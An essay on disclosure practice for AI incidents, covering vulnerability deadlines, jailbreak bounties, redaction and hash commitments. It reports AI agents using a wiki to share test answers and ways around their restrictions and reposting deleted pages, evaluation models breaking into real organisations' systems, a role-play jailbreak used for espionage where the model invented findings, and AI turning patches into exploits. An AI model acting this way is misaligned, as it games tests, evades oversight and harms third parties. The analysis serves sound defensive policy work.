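Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, has received reports of software flaws since 1988 and arranged fixes and embargoes with the affected vendors. Researchers still disagreed about how long a vendor should be allowed to keep a flaw secret.

Google's security engineers set out the two main positions in a blog post, *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010). Supporters of full disclosure wanted everyone to get the details of a flaw at once, because attackers might already be using it, users could take precautions, and the vendor would have to fix it quickly. Supporters of what people then called responsible disclosure wanted the finder to tell the vendor privately and publish after the flaw was fixed, so that users were not exposed in the meantime.

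Evans and colleagues generally practised "responsible disclosure" but thought vendors were abusing it. Some vendors had used the principle to put off repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers found the same flaws with the same tools. The name also made researchers who lost patience and published look irresponsible, even if the vendor had left its customers exposed. The term "coordinated disclosure" at least avoids that judgment.

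The engineers proposed a deadline of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software. If a vendor missed it, the researcher would publish an analysis of the flaw along with any workarounds. They later added that they did not mean publication as a punishment. They thought that after 60 days, users were better off knowing enough to switch off a service or restrict access to it. Google moved to a 90-day deadline in February 2015.

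Other organisations set different deadlines. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, generally allowed 120 days. In 2022 it cut this to 30 to 90 days for flaws left by failed patches, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). The range of 30 to 120 days suggests that these periods are conventions rather than figures derived from data on attacks.

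With a deadline, even an arbitrary one, a flaw no longer stays secret just because the vendor does nothing. The finder publishes the details when the deadline passes unless somebody gives a good reason for more time. This works only if the vendor believes the finder will publish, and vendors soon stop believing a finder who grants every extension.

In July 2025 Project Zero also began to publish a short notice within a week of each private report. According to Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the notice gives the vendor, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. He had mixed feelings about it. In the terms used for AI incidents, the notice gives only the first level of detail, that something happened. Naming the product creates a small attention hazard, which grows if an attacker can have an AI model search that product for the flaw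 unattended.

### Working out the best waiting period

A deadline is useful because vendors can often repair a flaw faster than they choose to. Larkfield has to pay for a quick repair, but its customers suffer most of the damage from a delay, so it will tend to take longer than would be best for everyone. If nothing could change the date of the repair, the finder should wait for it before publishing.

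In an invented example, a software vendor takes 180 days over every repair unless someone sets a deadline, in which case it uses all the time allowed. Half of its flaws need at least 25 days of work and half need 60, and the finder cannot tell which are which. A flaw attracts s attacks a day while it is secret, from people who found it themselves, and two a day once it is public. The attacks stop when the vendor repairs the flaw.

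Suppose a flaw attracts *s* attacks a day while it is secret and two a day while it is public and unrepaired. With a 60-day deadline, which the vendor always meets, each flaw attracts 60*s* attacks. With a 30-day deadline, an easy flaw attracts 30*s* attacks, and a hard one attracts 30*s* plus another 60 during the month when it is public and unrepaired. If easy and hard flaws are equally common, the average is 30*s* + 30, which is lower than 60*s* when *s* is greater than 1. The shorter deadline is therefore better if a secret flaw attracts more than half as many attacks a day as a public one.

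| Deadline | Average attacks per flaw if attackers rarely find it themselves (s = 0.1) | Average if they often do (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 270 |
| 90 days | 9 | 135 |
| 60 days | 6 | 90 |
| 30 days | 33 | 75 |

When attackers rarely find flaws themselves, the best deadline in the table is the shortest one the vendor can always meet. When they often do, 30 days is better, but only because of the flaws that are easy to repair. A flaw that is hard to repair leads to 105 attacks under the 30-day deadline and 90 under the 60-day one. This supports giving hard repairs an extension, but doing so gives every vendor a reason to call its repair hard.

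The example also leaves out steps users can take to protect themselves. If half of them switched off the affected feature as soon as they heard about the flaw, a public flaw would attract one attack a day instead of two, and the 30-day deadline would be better at any s above 0.5. Such steps make little difference for a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, because only Larkfield can change the chatbot and the likely victims may not even use it. There is therefore more reason to wait for the fix.

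### What AI does to the waiting period

The 90-day convention assumed that the person who found a flaw would probably be the only one who knew about it for a while. In April, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let people buy things from an online shop for free, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asks how many others found it and didn't report it, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

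Another of his examples shows that an embargo can fail because it binds only the people who agreed to it. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with the organisations that distribute versions of the Linux operating system not to disclose a flaw for five days. Other people had independently found the same class of flaw, and they published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch.

Google and Anthropic, which both find many software flaws, changed their disclosure rules this month. Google announced its change on 13 November (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*). Its Project Zero team will now publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028 (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after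 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026). On 16 November, Anthropic announced a limit of 30 days for serious flaws that its Claude models find in other organisations' software, and 45 days for the rest. These limits apply to reports made from 1 January 2027.

Project Zero's main reason is rediscovery, which raises s in the example. It also dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a patch, because AI models can now quickly turn a patch into an attack. Anand did this in 30 minutes with a patch for React, a popular tool for building websites. Hosted chatbots don't have this problem because their users receive no patch.

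The evidence of rediscovery is suggestive but incomplete. Anand chose his cases to make a point. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate bug reports as in 2023, but it may also be receiving far more reports overall, so the chance that a second person finds any given flaw may have risen much less. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as saying that it was seeing a higher rate of rediscovery as models improved. Finders who measure this rate could publish it, and it would be a much better basis for a deadline than a round number.

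Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, goes further than either company. He regards any reported flaw found with AI as already public, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). If that were literally true, delaying publication would protect nobody. It is probably an exaggeration for flaws that are expensive to find, and Google's researchers had seen attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

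Project Zero consulted vendors before it set the new deadlines. They worried that a sudden change would expose unrepaired flaws, that they would have to fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, and that some vendors would stop trying. Phasing in the deadlines over more than a year addresses the first worry better than the second. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and the same maintainers have to deal with everyone else's reports too. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up".

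Google and Anthropic disagree about whether a severe flaw should have a shorter deadline. Google's Project Zero argues that severity affects the damage to users but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. The invented example supports this up to a point, because making every attack ten times as harmful multiplies all the totals by ten and leaves the best deadline unchanged. But the example covers a maintainer with only one flaw to fix. A maintainer with forty reports and two engineers must decide what to fix first, and Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws gives them an order to work in.

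Ninety days is probably too long to withhold details of a jailbreak of a hosted model, because developers can often block the jailbreak much sooner. A researcher could reasonably offer the developer 30 days, with more time if variants still work in tests.

### Where AI incidents do not fit

An embargo that lasts until a problem is fixed will never end if no fix exists. A developer cannot repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and nobody yet knows how to stop a model from ever deceiving its users. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that addresses this by treating the two kinds of problem differently.

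Transluce counts a universal jailbreak as a security vulnerability if attackers could use it to do concrete harm and a specific repair is feasible. It generally tells the developer about such vulnerabilities first and publishes within 60 days. For deception, flattery and other faults in a model's behaviour, it decides case by case whether to give advance notice, based on whether the developer could and would fix the fault in time and whether publicity would help people choose safer products without giving attackers much help.

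Transluce may also withhold specific details that would mainly help attackers, especially when nobody can repair the system. This policy is sensible for instructions on making a weapon, but it also means that some details of an open-weight model's weaknesses could stay secret indefinitely, with no deadline for reviewing the decision.

A second difficulty is that one jailbreak may work on many developers' models. Telling more developers protects more people but makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the prompt, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten recipients and 64% with fifty. Leaving developers out is also risky, because their users stay exposed for the whole embargo while no one works on a fix. Researchers could reduce the problem by testing the smaller developers' models themselves and sending the prompt only to those whose models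 are vulnerable.

Dangerous capabilities and loss-of-control events fit coordinated disclosure even less well. When testers discover that a model can help design a toxin, the model is working as built, and the people who need warning may be companies that make DNA. When an agent breaks into someone else's system, the developer has to tell the victim, which may need to fix its own flaws before anyone describes the attack publicly.

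### The developers' own rules

OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for publishing flaws it finds in other organisations' software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says this is because the company's models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to repair properly. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent, but may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor has not acted diligently, or if the public interest requires it.

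Seventeen months later, Google and Anthropic shortened their disclosure deadlines because AI was finding a growing number of bugs. OpenAI's approach is kinder to volunteer maintainers who are doing their best, but a vendor that doesn't know when OpenAI will disclose a bug has less reason to prioritize the repair. The old arguments about secrecy began with the same problem.

OpenAI has separate rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its own models. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Any employee can flag an incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a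 minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

OpenAI's framework reverses the usual order of coordinated disclosure. OpenAI intends to publish even when it has not fully explained or mitigated the behaviour, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. That seems right for most of these cases. For example, a criminal would learn almost nothing from reading that one model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source.

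The deadlines are weakest for the most serious incidents. Varghese reported in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone into the category for large investigations. The weaker deadlines are understandable, since such cases often involve outsiders who need a warning and time to make repairs. But OpenAI could still publish a dated notice that an investigation was open, much as Project Zero did for software flaws.

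Anthropic's unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, set up after the government forced the model offline in June, is closer to traditional coordinated disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, may tell other affected developers, and may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists them as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, counted from when the company becomes aware of it. Companies report to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. An agent's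 misbehavior may fit neither category if it doesn't breach anyone's security or do measurable harm.

| Rules | What they cover | Who hears first | When the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | Flaws in software | The vendor | After 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | Flaws Claude finds in others' software | The vendor or maintainer | After 30 or 45 days |
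| OpenAI's outbound policy | Flaws OpenAI finds in others' software | The vendor or maintainer | No fixed date |
| OpenAI's misalignment framework | Misbehaviour by its own models | OpenAI's safety and alignment teams | Within 6 or 12 business days, with no fixed date for complex cases |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anthropic | After coordinating the timing with Anthropic |
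| Transluce | Flaws Transluce finds in AI systems | Usually the developer | Generally within 60 days for security vulnerabilities |
| EU code of practice | Serious breaches and harms | The AI Office and national authorities | No public report |

### Confidentiality agreements in bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

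There are good reasons for some confidentiality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a jailbreak published before the fix could cause serious harm. A bounty may also involve an unreleased product. Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and gave participants access to unreleased safeguards. Anthropic said it was starting by invitation to refine its processes and respond promptly to submissions. That explains why it limited the number of participants, but it does not explain why they should stay silent afterwards.

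Most of these reasons no longer apply once the developer has fixed the jailbreak and released the product. Publishing the harmful answers is still dangerous at that point, but reporting that someone got past the safeguards is not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that agreements with no end date mainly protect the developers' reputations. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

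A more practical objection is that the agreements do not clearly allow a participant to tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its models. One company may therefore fix the problem while the others never hear of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want explicit exceptions for other affected developers and for governments. These would do the first developer very little harm, beyond perhaps some embarrassment.

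Researchers who refuse to sign have few good alternatives. Some post their jailbreaks on X, where attackers can use them immediately. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Developers may have a legal reason to avoid unsolicited reports, because written evidence that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them for negligence.

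Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure after the Fable 5 dispute, rather than a difference in severity. The timing supports this, but there may be another explanation. A company can patch software after a jailbroken model finds a flaw in it, but there is no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a new pathogen. That would justify tighter secrecy about a model's biological answers, but not about how many jailbreaks researchers found or how long the developer took to fix them.

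Both authors have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper has had a serious report go unanswered, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers. Even so, the bounty terms they quote make their central complaint hard to dismiss.

### Clearinghouses and government intake

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a single independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year round. It would check submitters' identities, grade every report on the same scale, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish and pay a bounty from developers' contributions. It would also publish figures on how often people jailbreak each model, how serious the jailbreaks are, and how quickly the developer fixes them.

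Those figures would be useful even to people who never read the reports, because they would show which developers need a deadline and how long a realistic one should be. Consistent grading would also help, since companies may disagree widely about how serious a jailbreak is. Like a government office that collects incident reports, a clearinghouse would be a valuable target for attackers, but it could limit the damage from a breach by deleting prompts after the fix and keeping only the descriptions. Because developers would fund its bounties, it would also need some protection against a company that threatened to stop paying after a bad grade.

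FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from six American universities released in July 2026, is a more modest start. It sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process, which avoids building a new institution, but developers have to choose to take part. The center's experience is also with software, and someone still has to judge whether a model's instructions for a chemical weapon would work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose bringing in outside specialists for that.

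The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks and defences. This could be the fastest way to pass on details of a jailbreak that affects several members, because they do not have to negotiate terms each time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Developers outside the Forum would still need someone else to warn them.

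CNAS proposes that the US government do much of this work. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would meet developers every month and run a permanent intake process. Officials would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity, share the findings within government and authorise public disclosure. They would match the response to the risk, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. In the Fable 5 dispute, a process like this could have given both sides the same test results before anyone shut the model down.

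A government office might be even more useful for dangerous capabilities. A developer that finds its model can attack electricity networks may not know which operators are vulnerable, and would probably be unable to warn them all without the news getting out. Officials responsible for those networks could pass on a warning that described the threat without naming the model or explaining how testers had elicited the capability. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI is working on proposed ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

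The weak point in the CNAS proposal is officials' power to authorise publication. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, and it might prefer to keep a jailbreak secret if it was useful against a foreign target. Officials could also delay a report that embarrassed them, just as some software vendors once delayed fixes. Researchers would be better protected if they could disclose that a jailbreak exists, and its general class, after a fixed number of days unless officials explained in writing why they needed longer.

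## Redaction, and proving a claim without publishing the detail

Redaction means taking details out of a report and publishing the rest. It lets a developer warn people before a fix is ready, and hold back material that will never be safe to release, such as instructions a model gave for making a weapon. It can fail if readers work out what is missing, or if so much is missing that they can't check what is left.

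### Editing a report line by line

The five levels of detail give an editor a starting point, but one level can contain both harmless and dangerous facts, so the editor has to ask of each line whether an attacker would need it, whether affected parties need it to protect themselves, and whether the public needs it to judge the developer's conduct. When attackers and defenders both need a fact, the editor can often publish a vaguer version and send the exact one privately to the defenders.

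In this invented example, Larkfield's staff have written a full internal account of the jailbreak that led to the attack on two freight companies.

| In the full report | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In March a user jailbroke the chatbot and used it to write malicious software. | Keep | Customers and the public need to know, and attackers already assume that jailbreaks are possible. |
| The software locked Harrow Freight and Tansley Haulage out of their files for four days. | Generalise to "two freight companies" | The public needs to know the harm. The victims can decide whether to name themselves. |
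| An update had disconnected the safety classifier from the small-business version. | Keep | Larkfield has reconnected it, and customers need to know whether they had the faulty version. |
| An engineer noticed the fault two weeks before the attack, and her manager postponed the repair. | Keep, without names | An attacker cannot use this, and it matters more than any other line for judging Larkfield. |
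| The user's approach, step by step | Generalise to "role play" | Other developers can get the full account privately. |
| The same approach works on another developer's model. | Remove until that developer has a fix | It would send attackers to a model that is still vulnerable. |
| The user wrote about a third of the code without help. | Keep | Readers can judge how much uplift the chatbot gave. |
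| Monitoring took nine days to flag the account because of one alert setting. | Keep the nine days, remove the setting | The delay is evidence about Larkfield's performance. The setting could help the next user avoid notice. |
| Fingerprints of the malicious files | Keep | A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Companies can search for it, but nobody can rebuild the software from it. |
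| Fourteen prompts and the software itself | Remove | Copying them takes little skill. Vetted investigators can ask for them. |

Larkfield's lawyers will probably want to cut the line about the engineer. They may have legal reasons, but the line is not an information hazard, because knowing that a manager postponed a repair doesn't make any attack easier. If Larkfield wants to remove a line for safety, it should be able to say what kind of attacker the cut would stop.

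The line about the other developer is difficult to redact for a different reason. If Larkfield marks the gap with "removed because another company's model is still vulnerable", readers will learn most of the secret from the label. Larkfield could instead write that it has withheld one paragraph to protect a third party and will review the decision on a stated date.

### Publishing the structure and keeping the numbers

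Risk models break a possible disaster into steps and estimate how likely each step is. Some of the 22 experts at the 2026 workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested that a model's structure is often more useful to share than its numerical parameters. The parameters may be more sensitive, and they are less likely to apply in other settings.

Larkfield's risk model might have four steps: a user defeats the safeguards, gets working malware, breaks into a company and demands a ransom. Another developer could use that outline to look for weak points in its own product. If Larkfield added that its classifier missed 3% of requests for malware, an attacker could estimate how many attempts to make. The other developer would learn little from the figure, because its own classifier would have a different miss rate.

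This suggestion comes from a workshop on risk models, and nobody has tested it on incident reports. Participants also wanted to reserve some structural details for trusted technical bodies, so they did not regard structure as always safe to publish. A template hazard, such as an account of how a gang organised its AI agents, consists entirely of structure. The public also needs some of the numbers, because Larkfield can't expect anyone to accept that a disaster is unlikely if it publishes the four steps and none of the probabilities.

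### How readers fill the gaps

Readers may be able to find a redacted detail elsewhere. Suppose Larkfield withholds the alert setting, but its monitoring software supplier has published an article naming Larkfield as a customer, and the software's manual lists the default settings. Readers could guess the setting by combining Larkfield's report with the article and the manual, though none of the three reveals much by itself. Larkfield should therefore search for what is already public and ask the victims and suppliers what they intend to publish. Three organisations published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion, so a detail removed from only one account could still have appeared in another.

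A description can also be too specific even without a name. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) withheld the name of a program in which Anthropic's model had found an unrepaired flaw. But they disclosed that it was a virtual machine monitor, which keeps customers' programs apart on a shared server, and that it was in production use and written in a memory-safe language. Few programs fit that description, so a specialist could have made a short list of candidates. They probably included these facts because the flaw was surprising in a program of that kind, but "a program widely used in cloud computing" would have been safer.

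Removing the technical description of a software flaw also does little good if the corrected code is public, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only a flaw's catalogue number and a pointer to the code change that fixed it, and the model wrote working exploits without human help. Writing such an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. One of the harder ones took the model less than a day and cost under $2,000.

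AI models can fill gaps in prose too. Larkfield could check for this before publication by running two copies of a capable model on its own computers. It would give one copy the redacted report and the other only the headline, then ask both to reconstruct the user's approach. If both succeed, the report adds little to what a model can already work out. If only the copy with the report succeeds, the remaining text reveals the method. If neither succeeds, the redaction works against that model, though perhaps not against a later one.

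### What Anthropic left out of its espionage report

An editor who worries about all of these readers may cut so much that nobody can check the report. Critics complained that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) left out too much to be checked. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code tool to break into computer systems. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people approving the main steps.

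The report describes six phases of the campaign, the kinds of tool involved and the division of work between people and AI. It identifies role play as the trick that won Claude's cooperation but includes no prompts. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. That detail was worth keeping because it helps readers judge the danger and might discourage imitators.

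Anthropic named the victims' industries but not the victims. It also left out the group's code, the evidence for blaming China and any technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the group used or fingerprints of its files. It told the authorities and industry partners about the campaign, and shared information with affected organisations where it thought appropriate.

Security researchers objected to the missing indicators because indicators have two uses. A company can search its own records for a listed address and discover that the same group has been inside its network. Researchers can compare the list with earlier attacks to judge whether the attribution is plausible. Without indicators, a company that Anthropic had not contacted could not look for this group specifically, and outsiders had to take the attribution on trust.

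Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* defends AI developers' threat reports against security professionals who dismiss them as marketing. The research firm agrees that the reports are partly marketing, but argues that only AI developers can see how attackers use their models, so without the reports outsiders would know nothing about it. It also thinks it unfair to expect AI developers' reports to match the standard of those from the largest security companies. This defense is a good reason to read the reports, but a weaker reason to accept their claims without evidence.

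The details of the case provide a better defence. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on standard, publicly available tools that legitimate security testers also use, so fingerprints of those tools would have set off many false alarms. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it may have had little evidence from inside the victims' networks. As with the distillation campaigns, publishing the indicators could also have prompted the attackers to change them.

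That last point was weaker by November, because Anthropic had banned the group's accounts, so the group must have known that someone had noticed. The group might not have known which of its servers Anthropic had identified, but Anthropic could have published the oldest addresses, or at least stated how many addresses it had and who had received them.

Even a full list would not have supported the figure of 80 to 90%. To check the figure, someone would have to read Anthropic's records of the group's requests and see how the company had separated the AI's work from the human operators'. Those records contain working material that Anthropic could not sensibly publish, but an outsider could have examined them in confidence. The report mentions no such review.

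### Letting an outsider read the full text

Anthropic had arranged this kind of review for a different document about two weeks earlier. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible. The public version was redacted, but METR, the research group that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, read both the redacted and the full text.

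METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions in four respects:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the public reasons for removing it
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any missing passage affected METR's disagreements with the report.

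METR found Anthropic's redactions small and reasonable. They covered details such as how the company filtered its training data, and Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Without that confirmation, a reader could not tell whether an unmarked page was complete.

METR's questions also led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A reader of the public version could hardly have found this error, because the evidence was inside the company.

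The review still depended heavily on Anthropic. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication but made no changes. METR managed to interview only one employee to test the company's written answers and could not verify its estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and is more specific about the cuts. Each of the five has a footnote giving a reason. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR would have labelled the last one "public safety and operational security", and thought that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little harm. Readers can't see the passages, but these comments make METR more convincing than a reviewer who approved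 every cut without comment.

METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included the information it provided in private. METR disclosed some of that information in its review, including that an automated check had failed on 4% of the model's training environments. A company can therefore pass a review of its redactions and still leave readers uninformed by leaving an awkward fact out of the draft. The reviewer of an incident report should be able to see the underlying records and ask what is missing.

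Review also takes time. METR's first review took about ten weeks from its official start to publication. Larkfield's customers could not wait that long for a warning, so Larkfield would have to publish its redacted report first and add the reviewer's judgement later.

### Sealing the evidence with a cryptographic commitment

A cryptographic commitment lets someone publish a fingerprint of a document now and the document later. Readers can then check that nobody changed the text in between. The fingerprints that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview's unrepaired flaws were commitments of this kind. The method works as follows:

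1. Anthropic writes a file describing the flaw.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string.
3. It publishes the hash. Nobody has a practical way to work backwards from a hash to an unknown file.
4. It reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software.
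5. After the agreed period, it publishes the file.
6. Anyone can run the published file through the same formula. If the result matches the earlier hash, this is the file that Anthropic sealed, because finding two different files with the same hash is practically impossible.

Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the files behind their hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Anthropic has since turned the practice into a public ledger, which listed 7,349 hashes on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Before Anthropic reports a flaw, its entry shows only the hash and a date. The entry also shows the flaw's severity once Anthropic has told the maintainer, and the software's name once the disclosure period ends. According to *About this dashboard*, the file behind each hash can include the flaw's location, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings. If someone later revises a rating, readers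 can compare it with the original.

A matching hash proves the file has not changed, but not that anything in it is true. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the sealed files "could be empty". Until Anthropic opens a file, readers have to trust that it describes a real flaw, and some of the files probably do not. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings by 2 November and rejected about 6%. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that check.

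The date of a commitment needs separate proof. Anthropic takes the commitment dates on its ledger from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash. An outsider can prove only that a hash existed by the day someone saved a copy of the page.

Commitments also allow cheating, because someone could commit to a hundred different predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder by keeping each withdrawn entry on the list with its hash and date, so readers can count the entries that were never revealed. But nothing forces Anthropic to list every finding. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, compared an earlier version of the ledger with public records and noticed that a known flaw in the FreeBSD operating system was missing. The dashboard of 2 November includes that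 flaw.

A sealed file is of little use if it is never opened. Garrity also counted ten findings that Anthropic had not disclosed after its usual 90 days, with 168 more approaching the limit. Anthropic's policy allows extensions and exceptions, so these delays did not necessarily break it, but so many exceptions make it hard for an outsider to tell when a file is late.

If Larkfield used this method, it would need to take care with short facts. If it published a hash of one victim's name, anyone could hash the name of every freight company and check for a match in less than a second. Larkfield could prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and revealing the number later. Anthropic's files contain so much technical detail that nobody could realistically guess one exactly.

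Larkfield should also hash each removed passage separately. With a single hash for the whole report, it would have to publish the fourteen prompts to prove what it had originally written about the alert setting. With separate hashes, it could reveal the setting once it had changed its monitoring and keep the prompts private permanently. Regulators who received the prompts in confidence could still check that they had the same version as everyone else.

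### Requiring a reason for each cut

Reviews and commitments are voluntary, so a company can use them only when it expects to look good, whereas a legal duty applies either way. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the safety documents they must publish. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, large developers must publish a framework every year explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and may make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

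The law firm ZwillGen advises companies against redacting so much that the disclosure no longer serves its purpose, and notes that misleading statements can lead to civil liability. That risk gives developers some reason to be careful, but readers can't easily test a stated justification without seeing the missing text. A developer could write "cybersecurity" beside a redacted paragraph about its own negligence, and an ordinary reader would have no way to object. Even where METR found Anthropic's redactions reasonable, it thought one label was incomplete. The duty to give reasons would be much stronger if an outsider checked them against the full text.

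The duty also does not cover most of the reports discussed here. It applies to safety documents that the law requires a developer to publish, whereas incident reports under SB 53 go to the state in confidence. A company that publishes its own account of an incident, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, does not have to explain what it left out.

Larkfield could follow the same rule voluntarily. It could write that it had removed fourteen prompts and the resulting software because people could reuse them, and one alert setting because it was still changing its monitoring. It could add that it would publish the setting by 1 June or explain the delay. Readers would learn almost nothing from "Some details redacted for security reasons". With the fuller explanation, a journalist would know what to ask for in June, and an attacker would gain very little.

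## What the public loses when details are withheld

A company can redact a report only if it has decided to write one. In 2026, several AI incidents had no public report for weeks or months, although the developers involved knew about them for at least part of that time.

### The argument for withholding

The argument for keeping a detail from the public has three premises:

1. The detail would help attackers.
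2. The people who need it can get it privately.
3. Whoever withholds it does so for those reasons, and would have published it otherwise.

The third premise doesn't affect how dangerous the detail is. Even if Larkfield hides a jailbreak prompt only to avoid bad press, the prompt is still dangerous to publish. But outsiders usually can't check the first two premises without seeing the detail, so they have to rely on the company's judgement. The company's motive affects how much they should trust that judgement.

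### Three late disclosures

On 24 May 2026, OpenAI agents began posting on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. They used it to swap answers to timed web-research tasks and to share ways around their restrictions, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A moderator noticed in June and began deleting pages, and the agents posted backups. On 21 June someone on OpenAI's network browsed the site, and the posting stopped the next day.

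Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale, found the pages in late August. Seetharaman and Satter reported the discovery for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the report. Satter asked why the company had waited until after the story, and it did not immediately answer.

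The second case involved Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers. In April and May its test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, although the models' instructions said there was no connection. Models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found its three cases in a review that began on 23 July, and published them a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced it on 4 August. Meta's case was public by 7 August.

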